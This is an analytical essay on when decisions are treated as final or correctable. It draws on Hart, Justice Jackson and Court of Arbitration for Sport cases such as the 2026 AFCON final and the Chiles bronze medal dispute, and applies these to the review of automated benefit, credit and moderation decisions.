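# Finality and correction in automated decisions, and the field of play doctrine in sport

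## What makes a decision final, and what makes it correctable

Finality is the rule that a decision stands and binds the people it concerns, whether or not it was right. Courts, sports officials and public agencies all rely on some version of this rule, but they also correct some of their decisions, and how readily they do so varies greatly between fields. If a football referee awards a penalty for a foul that never happened, and the penalty wins the match, the result will almost always stand, even if the referee later watches the recording and admits the mistake. But a tribunal can reverse a benefits office's wrongful cut to a claimant's payments and order the office to pay what it withheld.

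Under the field of play doctrine, sports tribunals do not re-decide the calls that officials make during competition unless there was a fault such as bad faith or arbitrariness. Similar questions about when to reopen a decision now arise with software that decides, or helps to decide, whether a claimant keeps a benefit, a post stays online or an applicant gets a loan. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. In an AI-assisted decision, a person judges the case using a score, flag or recommendation from software.

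A legislature or a company can make either kind of decision final by rule, but a decision is correctable only if somebody can find the error and undo its effects. A referee's call can be final even when television viewers see within seconds that it was wrong. A benefit decision may be open to appeal in law but impossible to correct in practice, because the claimant never learns which figure the office got wrong.

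### Final and still wrong

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a game to explain how a decision can be both final and mistaken. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued against the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. A supreme court's ruling can be wrong, although saying so can seem pedantic because the court has the last word and the criticism changes nobody's rights.

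Hart imagined a game whose players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. They then appoint a scorer and make his rulings final. From that point a player's own count does not affect the result, and in this sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as best he can. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses, so no ruling could be mistaken.

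Hart accepted that finality has a drawback. A scorer may make honest mistakes, be drunk, or cheat. The players can add an appeal to a higher authority, but appeals must end somewhere, with another fallible person, so no rulebook can provide for correcting every breach of its rules. Hart also thought that rules have a core of settled meaning and a vague edge where the scorer has to choose. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he allowed judges some discretion but denied that this turns their work into scorer's discretion.

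A game is still cricket if the scorer occasionally rules wrongly. But if wrong rulings become frequent, or the scorer abandons the scoring rule, either the players stop accepting his rulings or the game becomes a different one, "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever he says it is. An agency that uses a program to decide benefits has made a similar change to its own rules once its staff treat the program's output as the definition of who qualifies and stop comparing it with the statute.

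Some philosophers of sport deny that an umpire's call can be false. On 2 June 2010 the Detroit pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base, when the umpire Jim Joyce called a runner safe. After seeing the video, nearly everyone, including Joyce, thought the runner was out. Joyce apologised, but the call stood. Griffioen (2015) argues in *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong* that being "safe" means being entitled to the base, and that only the umpire's call can give a runner that entitlement. On her view, the call creates a fact about what the players may do rather than reporting one. She still accepts that an umpire can be mistaken about whether the runner beat the ball, and that a careless or biased call is a bad call.

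She is therefore closer to Hart than her title suggests, since both leave room for facts that do not depend on the official. She wants to protect the umpire's authority. If umpires only report facts, she notes, a robot or a sensor could do the job. NHPR's *Nobody's Perfect* describes the same split, between people who see the umpire as a measuring instrument and people who see a special class of player. The second view has some appeal in baseball but very little in a benefits office, where the statute fixes the entitlement beforehand and the official has no audience.

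In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson denied that the U.S. Supreme Court has the last word because it never makes mistakes. He wrote of its justices, "we are infallible only because we are final." The case dealt with habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner challenges the legality of being held. The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen (1953)* notes that lawyers and historians often credit the case with broadening federal review of state criminal trials. Jackson thought such review had already gone too far. He wrote that whenever one court reviews another, it reverses a percentage of the decisions because judges have different outlooks, and that a reversal does not prove the result is more just. A court placed above the Supreme Court, he argued, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

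Jackson's argument depends on there being a standard of justice that a higher court can miss, so he agrees with Hart, even though his remark contradicts Hart if taken literally. He also cautioned that a reviewer's rank allows their decision to replace the original call or ruling, but the new decision is more likely to be right only if the reviewer has some other advantage, such as better evidence or more time. Sometimes the original decider has the advantage. Jackson recalled that trial judges see the witnesses and spend far more time on each case, which is why appeal courts normally accept their findings of fact unless the error is clear. He also feared that the occasional good petition from a prisoner would get lost among the bad ones. Prisoners filed 127 petitions against state convictions in federal district courts in 1941 and 541 in 1952, when 1.8% of petitioners succeeded.

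### Whether there is a right answer to miss

Reviewers can check whether an outcome was correct only if a correct outcome exists apart from the procedure. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) called a criminal trial a case of imperfect procedural justice because the right result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no procedure is sure to reach it. A lottery is a case of pure procedural justice because no particular winner is the right one, and any result of a fair draw is fair. Someone reviewing a lottery can ask only whether the organisers ran the draw honestly, while someone reviewing a trial can ask both whether it was run properly and whether the verdict was true.

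Like a criminal verdict, a penalty or a benefit cut can be wrong even when the procedure was followed, because the laws of football define a foul and a statute defines who qualifies for benefits. The legal scholar John R. Morss argues against Rawls that pure procedural justice, in which a fair procedure makes its outcome just, is the better model even for criminal law. His position is hard to reconcile with the case of a prisoner whom new evidence clears after a faultless trial. Most legal systems allow such a case to be reopened, which means setting aside a final decision because of new evidence or a serious fault in the procedure.

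People may want more than accuracy from an official. The sociologist Harry Collins, in a 2010 article listed in Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, argued that justice on the sports field is different from accuracy and that a restrained use of technology serves it best. In his account, television changed the position of umpires by giving every viewer good grounds to question a decision, which only players and sometimes the crowd had before. Umpires had always made errors, but broadcasting made them easy to find, and this led to pressure to correct them.

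### Evidence, adviser or decider

Technology can play three roles in a decision. It can supply evidence, as when a referee watches a replay and draws his own conclusion. It can advise, as when a program gives a caseworker a fraud score or a recommendation. Or it can decide, with an output that takes effect by itself. Professional baseball now has a challenge system in which cameras and software check an umpire's ball or strike call. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) stresses that this automated review can overturn the human call, whereas most earlier research looked at people accepting or rejecting algorithmic advice.

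Software and a person can each decide part of the same dispute. In the tennis matches that *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examines, the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye settles whether a challenged ball was in or out. If it reverses the call, the chair umpire may still have to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which means judging whether the player facing the shot could have returned it.

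Outside sport, whether software advises or decides has legal consequences. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) cites the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which established that producing an automated score can itself count as a "decision" under the article, so calling software an adviser does not necessarily exempt a company from these duties.

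Giving a human the final say can complicate a challenge. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set such cases aside as too complicated for their first analysis. The human may misuse a sound prediction or compensate for a bad one, so anyone contesting the result has to find out both what the software produced and how the human used it.

Whether a person or a machine decides first also matters. In the baseball and tennis systems, a person makes the first decision and a machine reviews it, whereas under Article 22 a person reviews the machine's decision. Reasons for trusting the reviewer in one arrangement do not necessarily apply in the other.

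### The direction and spread of errors

A decision-maker can wrongly act or wrongly fail to act. A referee may give a penalty for a fair tackle or wave play on after a real foul, and a platform may remove a harmless post or leave up one that its rules forbid. Statisticians call the first kind of error a false positive and the second a false negative. If the quality of evidence stays the same, requiring stronger evidence before acting usually reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

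The two errors also differ in who complains. In a match, every mistake hurts someone who is on the field and paying attention. A claimant whose benefit stops will notice, but one who is overpaid has little reason to appeal, and someone a platform failed to protect may have no decision to appeal. If only the subject of a decision can ask for a review, the reviewer will hear mostly about wrongful actions and refusals, and little about errors in the subject's favour or harm to third parties.

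Errors also differ in how many decisions they affect. Joyce's call was an isolated error that harmed one pitcher in one game and had no effect on the next umpire. A shared error is one fault in a rule, model or data source that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. Huang and Grote give the example of health systems that used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Each calculation might be done correctly and still use the wrong quantity.

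They therefore distinguish justifying a model from contesting a decision. Developers and the institutions that use a model have to justify it by showing that it is reliable across a whole population. When someone contests a single past decision, the person affected has to find the error. That person will seldom have the records or the training to recognise an error that also affects other people, and may win an appeal without anybody correcting the fault for the rest.

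### Describing a review

A review is any second look at a decision by someone or something able to change it. An appeal or a challenge is a review that an affected party starts. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), in Lausanne, is an arbitration body. All Olympic sports federations and many others accept it in their rules as the place to settle disputes. The Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, supervises CAS and can set aside its awards only on certain grounds. CAS's *Sports disputes* lists these grounds, which concern the make-up of the panel, its jurisdiction, the scope of its ruling, whether the parties were treated equally and heard, and public policy.

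Eight features are enough to describe most reviews, and the appeals procedure at CAS illustrates them.

| Feature | What it settles | Appeals at CAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Whether the affected person, an opponent or an outsider can ask | Anyone with a legal interest, after exhausting the sport's internal remedies |
| Deadline | How soon a party must ask and the reviewer must answer | Award due within four months of the close of evidence; special divisions at the Olympic Games work within 24 hours |
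| Reasons and evidence | What the parties get to see and may add | Written submissions and evidence from both sides, sometimes a hearing |
| Reviewer | Who looks again, and how independent they are | One arbitrator or a panel of three, with no earlier role in the dispute |
| Threshold for overturning | How strong the evidence of error must be before the reviewer may replace the first decision | Varies with the type of decision; very high for calls made during play |
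| Effect while pending | Whether the first decision operates until the review ends | CAS may suspend it |
| Remedy | What the reviewer can order | An award with the value of a national court judgment |
| Reach | Whether a finding extends to other cases | The award settles the dispute between the parties; CAS publishes appeal awards unless a party asks for confidentiality |

A weakness in one feature can make the others worthless. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for impartial reconsideration on a set timeline, with an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. It warns that appeals without these qualities lead people to see the process as a performance. It suggests that private companies have an appeal unit structurally separate from the rest of the firm, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

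The reasons and evidence a person needs depend on what the explanation is for. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision, which a person does because they believe it is wrong, from recourse, where they accept it as correct and want to know how to get a better one. Telling a rejected borrower that an income $5,000 higher would have secured the loan helps with recourse, but it does not show whether the lender recorded the borrower's current income correctly. *Beyond Explanation* therefore proposes ways for people to check that the system processed their data accurately, compare their treatment with that of people in similar situations, and test whether a correction changes the outcome.

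The threshold for overturning a decision should also be separate from the amount of evidence needed to start a review. Huang and Grote call the latter a triggering standard and set it at a serious possibility of error. Without that separation, an appellant might have to prove the whole case to obtain the records needed to prove it.

Deadlines can decide whether a case is reviewed on its merits, though they look like the most clerical of the eight. In a case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided together with *Brown v. Allen*, two men under sentence of death in North Carolina alleged violations of their constitutional rights at trial. Their lawyer had 60 days to serve the papers for an appeal. He delivered them by hand on the 61st day, though they would have been in time if he had posted them on the 60th to arrive on the 61st. The Court held, over Justice Felix Frankfurter's dissent, that the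 men had lost their right to a review of the merits.

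## The field of play doctrine at the Court of Arbitration for Sport

Article R57 of the CAS procedural code gives panels "full power to review the facts and the law", and they may replace the decision under appeal or annul it and send the case back. Panels use this power freely in doping cases, where they hear new evidence and reach their own view of what happened, but they generally refuse to use it on a referee's call. This restraint is the field of play doctrine, which CAS panels developed themselves over a series of awards.

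### Two conditions and five exceptions

The panel in *Japan Triathlon Union v International Triathlon Union* (CAS 2017/A/5373) held that a decision must meet two conditions to fall under the doctrine. Judges, referees, umpires or other officials responsible for applying the rules of the game must have made the decision on the playing field, and its effects must not reach beyond the field of play. Elitelaw's *The Doctrine of the Field of Play*, a law firm's guide to the awards, contrasts a referee's red card, which meets both conditions, with a three-match suspension for the same foul, which does not because a disciplinary body decides on it afterwards and it changes nothing in the match. The guide's examples of protected calls include a ruling on which triathlete crossed the line first and the disqualification of an athlete.

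A sport's rules may also allow a jury to review a call during the event or soon after it, and the doctrine does not prevent the jury from reviewing the call in full. Athletics has a jury of appeal for this purpose, and gymnastics lets a coach question a score through a procedure called an inquiry.

CAS can still overturn a call that meets both conditions if the appellant proves bias, malice, bad faith, arbitrariness or a mistake of law. A broad reading of the exception for mistakes of law would defeat the rule. A referee who gives a penalty for a fair tackle has misapplied the laws of football, and if every such mistake counted, CAS could review ordinary refereeing errors.

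The French boxer Mourad Aliev tried to use this opening at the Tokyo Olympics. The referee had disqualified him in a quarter-final for a blow that injured his opponent's eyebrow. Aliev argued that he had already received a warning for the same incident. He said that punishing him again was therefore a failure to apply the rules, on which a referee has no discretion, and not merely a poor judgement. CAS did not accept the distinction, although it did not rule out that the referee had made significant errors.

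Another Tokyo boxing case shows that an appellant gains little by arguing that the officials were wrong. Yuberjen Martínez of Colombia lost 4–1 on the judges' cards to a Japanese opponent who then left the arena in a wheelchair. The Colombian side alleged bad faith and arbitrariness, and submitted expert opinion that Martínez had landed more good punches. The panel gave no weight to opinions about the bout and considered the wheelchair irrelevant because the judges had to score what happened before the final bell. According to Elitelaw, an appellant needs proof of prejudice for or against a competitor.

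An appellant who fails to prove an exception loses on the merits, which is different from having no right to bring the case. Lawyers distinguish jurisdiction (whether a tribunal may hear this kind of dispute), admissibility (whether this party may bring this appeal now) and the merits (whether the appeal is right). CAS had to separate these questions in *Netherlands Antilles Olympic Committee v IAAF* (2009). The sprinter Churandy Martina had finished second to Usain Bolt in the 200 metres at the Beijing Olympics. Officials disqualified Wallace Spearmon, the American who finished third, for leaving his lane. The US Olympic Committee then appealed to the jury of the IAAF, the athletics federation, arguing that Martina had also left his lane. The jury agreed and disqualified Martina, and two other Americans moved up to silver and bronze.

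Martina's Olympic committee asked CAS to declare the American appeal to the jury invalid. The IAAF replied that CAS had no jurisdiction, because its rules made the jury's decision final and excluded any further appeal, "including to the Court of Arbitration for Sport". The sole arbitrator, Luigi Fumagalli, disagreed, reasoning that the Olympic Charter sends every dispute connected with the Games to CAS and that a federation cannot remove that jurisdiction by its own rule. But he then held that the finality rule and the field of play doctrine barred him from examining the merits. Without evidence of something exceptional such as bad faith, he could not review the jury's procedure either, so Martina stayed disqualified.

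Since the doctrine concerns the merits of an appeal, a panel must examine the evidence of bias or bad faith before dismissing the appeal, even if the federation's rules call the decision final. CAS panels have not always followed this approach. According to Hessert's *Field of play & strict liability*, the arbitrators in a 2022 case about a disqualified horse considered the doctrine when deciding whether the appeals were admissible.

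### From Atlanta to Athens

The doctrine goes back to *Mendy v AIBA*, a case decided by the temporary division that CAS set up for the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. The referee of a heavyweight quarter-final had disqualified the French boxer Christophe Mendy for a punch below the belt, and Mendy asked the arbitrators to overturn the decision. They refused because they considered it a purely technical decision for which the international boxing federation (AIBA) was responsible, and thought the officials at the ring were better placed to judge the blow. But they limited this restraint to technical decisions and kept the power to intervene if a decision broke the law or general legal principles.

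*Mendy* left open how bad a call had to be to justify review. At the Sydney Olympics in 2000, the arbitrators hearing the Mexican race walker Bernardo Segura's appeal gave corruption as an example of bad faith that would meet the standard. *Korean Olympic Committee v ISU* (2002), a case against the skating federation, turned this into a demanding test. The short-track skater Kim Dong-sung had crossed the line first in the 1,500 metres at Salt Lake City, but the referee disqualified him for impeding the American Apolo Ohno, who received the gold medal. The panel held that a call was not "arbitrary" merely because it was wrong, or even because no sensible person could have made it, since otherwise every call would be open to review. It required evidence, normally direct, that the official had favoured or been prejudiced against a particular team or person. The arbitrators acknowledged that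 this standard was hard to meet but said that a lower one would allow too many appeals.

CAS uses "arbitrary" more narrowly than most legal systems do. A court reviewing a public agency may call a decision arbitrary because no reasonable official could have made it, whatever the official's motives. After the Korean case, CAS lets even an absurd call stand if the referee made it honestly.

*Yang Tae-young v FIG* (2004) tested the doctrine on an admitted judging error. In the men's all-around final at Athens, the judges gave Yang's parallel bars routine a start value of 9.9, although its difficulty warranted 10.0. The start value is the maximum from which judges deduct for faults. Yang finished third with 57.774 points, behind Paul Hamm of the United States (57.823) and Yang's teammate Kim Dae-eun (57.811). With the missing tenth, he would have scored 57.874 and won gold. FIG, the international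 gymnastics federation, acknowledged the mistake and suspended three judges.

The panel dismissed the appeal anyway, so Yang's score remained final despite the error, like a mistaken ruling by Hart's scorer. The South Koreans had not protested in time under the competition rules, and the arbitrators held that an error identified with hindsight could not justify changing a result, whether or not the officials admitted it. They also doubted that adding a tenth would show who should have won. Yang and Hamm still had to perform on the horizontal bar after the mistake, and either might have performed differently with Yang in the lead.

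### A walk-off and a restart

These early cases concerned single calls, such as a low punch or a start value. The final of the 2025 Africa Cup of Nations raised the question of whether the doctrine also protects a referee's decision to continue a match that one team had left.

Senegal played the hosts, Morocco, in Rabat on 18 January 2026. With the score 0–0 in stoppage time, the referee, Jean-Jacques Ngambo Ndala, disallowed a Senegalese goal for a slight pull. He had whistled before the ball went in, so the video officials could not restore the goal. Five minutes later, a video review led to a penalty for Morocco. According to Wilson (2026), in *The 310-day final*, Senegal had already complained about security, training facilities and tickets, and had seen several borderline decisions go Morocco's way in earlier rounds. The Senegalese players walked off in protest. Hill Dickinson's *AFCON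 shockwave* reports that they stayed away for about 15 minutes, but the referee never abandoned the match. He restarted play when they came back, Morocco missed the penalty, and Senegal won 1–0 in extra time.

The Confederation of African Football (CAF) ruled on the walk-off twice. On 11 February its Disciplinary Board left the score unchanged, but on 17 March its Appeal Board declared that Senegal had forfeited the final and awarded it to Morocco.

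The Appeal Board relied on Articles 82 and 84 of the tournament regulations. Mondaq's *CAF v Senegal* reproduces Article 82, under which a team loses the match and is eliminated from the competition if, among other things, it will not play, or if its players leave before the match's "regular end" and the referee has not authorised this. Aird & Berlis' *Referee Finality vs. Competition Rules* notes that the penalty under Article 84 is a 3–0 defeat, unless the opponent already has a better score. Medias24's *Why CAF Sanctioned Senegal* (2026) reports that the Appeal Board decided by a majority and gave the provisions their ordinary meaning. Senegal had left before the match ended, with the score at 0–0, so the board recorded a 3–0 win for Morocco.

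Senegal appealed to CAS. Its federation argued that Ndala's decision to resume the match was a sporting decision, which nobody could review afterwards. Morocco mainly argued that the case concerned the disciplinary consequences of leaving the pitch, not an ordinary refereeing decision. It said the regulations fixed those consequences and the referee had no authority to waive them. Morocco also argued that Ndala had made an error of law by not ending the match, and that his decision to restart it was arbitrary. allAfrica's *Why CAS Rejected Morocco's Case, Restored Senegal's Victory* (2026) sets out these positions.

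On 24 November 2026 a panel of three arbitrators, including Fumagalli, unanimously found for Senegal. allAfrica's *Le « field of play », clé juridique du sacre sénégalais au TAS* (2026) divides the panel's reasoning into three parts. First, Law 5 of football puts the referee in charge of the match, so only Ndala could decide whether to resume or abandon it. By blowing his whistle, he showed that he considered the conditions for resuming met, with both teams back on the pitch and willing to play. Second, the field of play doctrine covered his decision because its effects stayed on the pitch and the panel found no arbitrariness or outside influence, despite the extreme tension in the stadium. Third, Articles 82 and 84 did not apply because the panel read them as settling the result only when a team's conduct leads the referee to abandon the match permanently.

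The outcome depended more on the panel's reading of the two articles than on the field of play doctrine. A panel could leave Ndala's restart in place and still find that Senegal had committed a forfeiting offence a quarter of an hour earlier. A team can properly complete a match and still lose it afterwards, for instance for fielding an ineligible player. The restart protects Senegal's win only if forfeiture depends on the referee ending the match. Whether it does is a question about the meaning of a regulation, which CAS has full power to decide and on which the referee has no special authority.

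On that question, the text favours Morocco more than the unanimous award suggests. Article 82 covers a team that leaves before the end without authorisation, and the part at issue does not require the team to stay away. But there are good arguments for the panel's interpretation. The article also eliminates the offending team from the competition "for good", which suits a team that has gone home better than one that returns and finishes the match. The literal reading would also have given Morocco two chances at the title, since its players took the penalty, played extra time and could have won on the pitch before their federation needed the forfeit.

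Earlier practice also supports the distinction. An opinion that IUSPORT published before the award compares the final with an earlier CAF match in which the Moroccan club Wydad stopped playing. After about ninety minutes of negotiations, Wydad's coach said his team would not resume under any circumstances. The referee then ended the match, and Wydad lost by default. The referee in the Rabat final never faced such a refusal.

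The CAS panel pointed out that CAF had already punished the walk-off in separate proceedings, sanctioning Senegal's federation, its coach Pape Thiaw and several players. By keeping discipline separate from the score, the panel could treat the walk-off as serious misconduct and still leave the football result as it was.

The doctrine is supposed to make results certain, but Wilson counts 310 days between the match and the award. Part of the delay was the parties' choice, as both declined an expedited procedure. However, CAS can apply the doctrine only when a case reaches it, and by the time this one did, CAF's Appeal Board had already replaced the result once.

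CAS gave the parties its full reasons on 24 November and said it would publish the award in due course unless they asked for confidentiality. Until then, outsiders have only the CAS summary, which does not show how the panel dealt with the exact words of Article 82.

Morocco may still appeal to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (also called the Swiss Federal Tribunal in English-language CAS documents). That court cannot annul an award on the ground that the panel misread tournament regulations, and allAfrica's *Pourquoi le Maroc ne pourra pas récupérer le titre* (2026) rates Morocco's chances as very low or nil. The Moroccan federation has therefore focused on the make-up of the panel. Gallagher's *Morocco maintains challenge to Senegal's AFCON reinstatement* (2026) reports that the federation alleges a telephone call between the arbitrator Ulrich Haas and the president of Senegal's federation,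 Abdoulaye Fall. Fall denies any contact, and Haas denies communicating directly with the parties. As of 2 December 2026, there was no confirmation that Morocco had filed an appeal. Swiss law allows thirty days from notification of the award, not counting the court's Christmas recess, so the deadline should fall in early January 2027.

### Four seconds and a tenth of a point

In the AFCON case, the panel had to decide what a referee's decision covered. A CAS panel also heard two complaints about the women's floor final at the Paris Olympics, and it examined one but refused to review the other.

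On 5 August 2024, the Romanian gymnasts Ana Maria Bărbosu and Sabrina Maneca-Voinea both scored 13.700, with Bărbosu ahead on the tie-break. Maneca-Voinea's score included a 0.1 deduction for stepping outside the floor area, which she did not contest at the time. Jordan Chiles of the United States performed last and scored 13.666, which put her fifth. Her coach then made an inquiry, which the senior jury accepted. It raised her score to 13.766, and Chiles received the bronze medal.

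The Romanian federation and both gymnasts went to the temporary CAS division in Paris. They argued that the coach had missed the one-minute deadline for an inquiry, and Maneca-Voinea argued that she had never left the floor area. On 10 August the panel ruled that the coach had spoken one minute and four seconds after Chiles's score appeared on the scoreboard. It restored Chiles's score of 13.666, which moved the bronze medal to Bărbosu, and ruled that it could not review Maneca-Voinea's deduction. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise* (2026) summarises these events.

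The bronze medal depended on the answers to both questions:

| | Inquiry in time | Inquiry late |
|---|---|---|
| **Deduction correct** | Chiles 13.766, Bărbosu 13.700, Maneca-Voinea 13.700. Bronze: Chiles | Bărbosu 13.700, Maneca-Voinea 13.700, Chiles 13.666. Bronze: Bărbosu |
| **Deduction wrong** | Maneca-Voinea 13.800, Chiles 13.766, Bărbosu 13.700. Bronze: Maneca-Voinea | Maneca-Voinea 13.800, Bărbosu 13.700, Chiles 13.666. Bronze: Maneca-Voinea |

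If the deduction was wrong, Maneca-Voinea should have had the medal whatever the coach did. The question CAS settled, about the four seconds, therefore mattered only if the judges had been right about her step.

The panel explained that the one-minute limit was a clear, fixed rule that allowed no tolerance, whereas the step was a matter for the judges on the floor. The Swiss court later described this as a distinction between legal rules and rules of the game. Neither description fits easily with the two conditions from the triathlon case. Competition officials had accepted the coach's inquiry, and the inquiry, like the deduction, affected the ranking in that final. Aliev had also argued, unsuccessfully, that a referee has no discretion over some rules.

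Martina's case, which concerned a challenge to one team's appeal to a competition jury, is even harder to reconcile with the Paris decision. Fumagalli held that the doctrine covered the procedure as well as the outcome. If the Paris panel had followed him, it would have left both the inquiry and the deduction alone, and Chiles would have kept her medal. However, Fumagalli also relied on the athletics rule that expressly excluded an appeal to CAS.

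Whether a foot touched the floor outside a line is as much a plain fact as whether a coach met a deadline, so the deadline's exactness is a weak defence of the Paris panel. A good camera angle may settle the question about the foot more easily than anyone can establish the exact second a coach started to speak. The panel's four-second finding later proved open to serious doubt.

A better argument is that the two rules serve different purposes. The boundary rule governs how judges score a routine, while the deadline limits when a jury may change a score, so a jury that accepts a late inquiry uses a power that has expired. Courts often check whether an official had the power to decide, even when they would not second-guess the decision itself. This distinction also gives the exception for mistakes of law a sensible scope, and it matches the AFCON award, where the panel examined whether Ndala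 had authority to restart the match. In Paris there was also less to defer to on the deadline, because FIG had made no arrangement for enforcing the one-minute limit. The judges had at least made a decision about Maneca-Voinea's step.

So the line is defensible in principle, but its use in Paris is much harder to defend. The one-minute limit exists so that everybody knows the result quickly. CAS enforced it five days later to take back a medal, and restored a score that the sport's own jury had found too low. An official with a stopwatch could have turned the coach away at once, and Chiles would still have finished fifth but would not have stood on the podium first.

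The arbitrators criticised FIG for having no mechanism to apply its own deadline. They wrote that they would have given bronze medals to all three gymnasts if they had been free to decide on grounds of fairness.

### Reopening the award in Switzerland

Shortly after the award, USA Gymnastics told CAS that it had found time-stamped video of the coach, Cécile Landi, asking for an inquiry 47 seconds after the score appeared and again at 55 seconds. CAS answered that its rules did not let it reconsider an award, even on conclusive new evidence. The only remaining recourse was the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which decided the challenges on 23 January 2026.

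Maneca-Voinea filed an appeal and a request for revision, the Swiss term for reopening. The Swiss court declared both inadmissible because whether she had stepped out of bounds was a question about the rules of the game, which courts do not review. This was in line with its earlier case law, including a decision cited by Elitelaw in which it reasoned that appeals to a judge must not constantly interrupt the game. The Swiss court applies the doctrine more strictly than CAS does. A CAS panel takes the case and then declines to re-decide the call, while the Swiss court did not accept Maneca-Voinea's case for examination.

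The court rejected Chiles's claim that one of the three CAS arbitrators lacked independence and impartiality, but it accepted her request for revision, together with a parallel request from USA Gymnastics. Under Article 190a of Switzerland's Private International Law Act, a party can have an arbitral award reopened if it later discovers decisive evidence that it could not have produced earlier despite taking due care. The party must make the request within 90 days of the discovery, and the evidence must have existed before the award, as a recording of the final would have. Only five days passed between the final and the award, which helps to explain how the parties could have missed the recording.

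The Swiss judges found it likely that the recording would change the award in Chiles's favour, since CAS could conclude from it that Landi had made the inquiry before the minute was up. They therefore set aside part of the award and sent the case back to CAS to weigh the recording. Huang and Grote's distinction between the evidence needed to start a review and the evidence needed to overturn a decision fits this arrangement well, because the court applied a test for reopening and left CAS to decide whether Landi was late.

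The court stressed that the circumstances were highly exceptional, and the judgments do not make new video a general way to avoid the field of play doctrine. The recording helped Chiles because CAS had already treated the deadline as reviewable, so new evidence could correct its finding on timing. The court did not change that treatment when it sent the timing question back. Even clear footage of Maneca-Voinea's feet would not have helped her, because no tribunal would have used it to re-score her routine.

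In its press release, the court does not discuss FIG's failure to monitor the deadline, so the criticism on record comes from the CAS arbitrators in 2024. The failure still matters for the new hearing. Because FIG did not record when Landi first spoke, CAS has no official time and must now, two years later, reconstruct it from a recording.

CAS does not appear to have re-decided the case. Its *Media Releases 2026* (2026), which runs to 27 November, lists no new award on the floor final, and Black Information Network's *Gymnast Awarded Jordan Chiles' Olympic Bronze Suspended Two Years* (2026) describes Chiles in early November as still fighting for the medal. The suspension in that headline is a separate matter. Reuters' *Olympic medallist Barbosu suspended for two years for whereabouts failures* (2026) attributes Bărbosu's ban to three failures under the rules that require athletes to be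 available for drug tests, all between September and December 2025, more than a year after the Paris final. The new panel has to decide whether Landi made her inquiry within the minute. If she did, Chiles's score returns to 13.766, which is enough for third place if Maneca-Voinea's deduction stands.

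## The reasons for leaving a call alone, tested on automated decisions

CAS panels have given several reasons for not re-deciding officials' calls, and people in sport commonly add others. Together they make a case with six premises:

1. The official was more expert than the tribunal, or better placed to see.
2. Later play depended on the call, so nobody can reconstruct the true result.
3. Other people need a prompt, settled result.
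4. Open review would bring a flood of claims and weaken officials.
5. The participants accepted the rules knowing that officials err.
6. Errors fall roughly evenly over time.

The reasons for leaving a call alone in sport do not automatically justify making a bank's or benefits agency's decisions final. Some depend on conditions that rarely exist outside sport, and several are weaker than they look even within it.

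### What the official saw

The panel in Mendy's boxing case deferred to the officials because they had a better view of the blow. In Segura's race-walking case, the arbitrators gave another reason, that CAS does not choose them for their expertise in officiating, according to *Lex Sportiva and Lex Ludica* (Foster, 2005). Cameras have weakened the argument about view but not the one about expertise. *Fair Play* (Madison, 2021), a law article about football's video assistant referee (VAR), describes a referee who has too much to watch and misses things because players block each other from view and sometimes set out to deceive. In baseball, a pitch is above home plate for about 10 milliseconds, and human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, according to *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025). A tribunal with a good recording may well see more than the official did, but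 it still has to know which kinds of contact a boxing referee treats as a foul.

CAS has also considered a result that came from a device. At the Sydney Olympics, a Bulgarian rower, Neykova, challenged the photo finish that placed her second. The panel thought this "different to that of a typical official's field of play decision", but it did not have to decide whether faulty equipment would justify reopening a result. She lost because she relied on footage from television cameras, and only the official cameras were directly on the finishing line.

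Unlike a referee, who watches the play, a program that calculates a benefit works from recorded figures. A reviewer can read the same figures and also ask the claimant for a payslip that the agency never entered. If the agency has kept the inputs and the version of the program, the reviewer can run the calculation again with one figure corrected, which nobody can do with a referee's call. *Semi-Automated Offside Technology in Professional Football* (2025) uses football's offside system to argue that high-stakes systems should be explainable and deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. If the agency kept no log, or the output varies from run to run, a reviewer can still decide the case afresh but may never learn what went wrong.

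The software may still be the better expert, and Hasday has a test for when everyone should accept that it is. He calls a pitch determinate if all umpires, human and robot, would agree on it after studying all the evidence. The software passes if the mistakes it avoids on determinate pitches outnumber the indeterminate pitches, because it would then make fewer mistakes than humans even if it got every indeterminate pitch wrong. If 95 pitches in 100 are determinate, and humans miss 8% of those while the software misses none, the software avoids 7.6 mistakes, which is more than the 5 indeterminate pitches.

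Courts seldom meet this test because lawyers tend to bring the disputed cases. Hasday thinks asylum claims, foreclosures and patent applications may come closer to baseball, where an umpire has to call every pitch. Routine benefit claims look similar, since an agency must decide them all. But a program that is right about 97% of all claims may be right far less often about the ones people appeal, so its overall accuracy is a poor reason for refusing to review an appeal.

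### Reconstructing the result and relying on it

Correcting an error afterwards may not produce the true result if the athletes kept competing after it, as Yang and Hamm did with one routine left. That reason does not apply to calls at the end of a contest. If Joyce had called the runner out, Galarraga would have completed his perfect game, and Kim Dong-sung had already crossed the finish line when the referee disqualified him. Correcting either call would not have required guessing how later play would have gone, yet both calls stood, so officials and tribunals must have had other reasons for leaving them alone.

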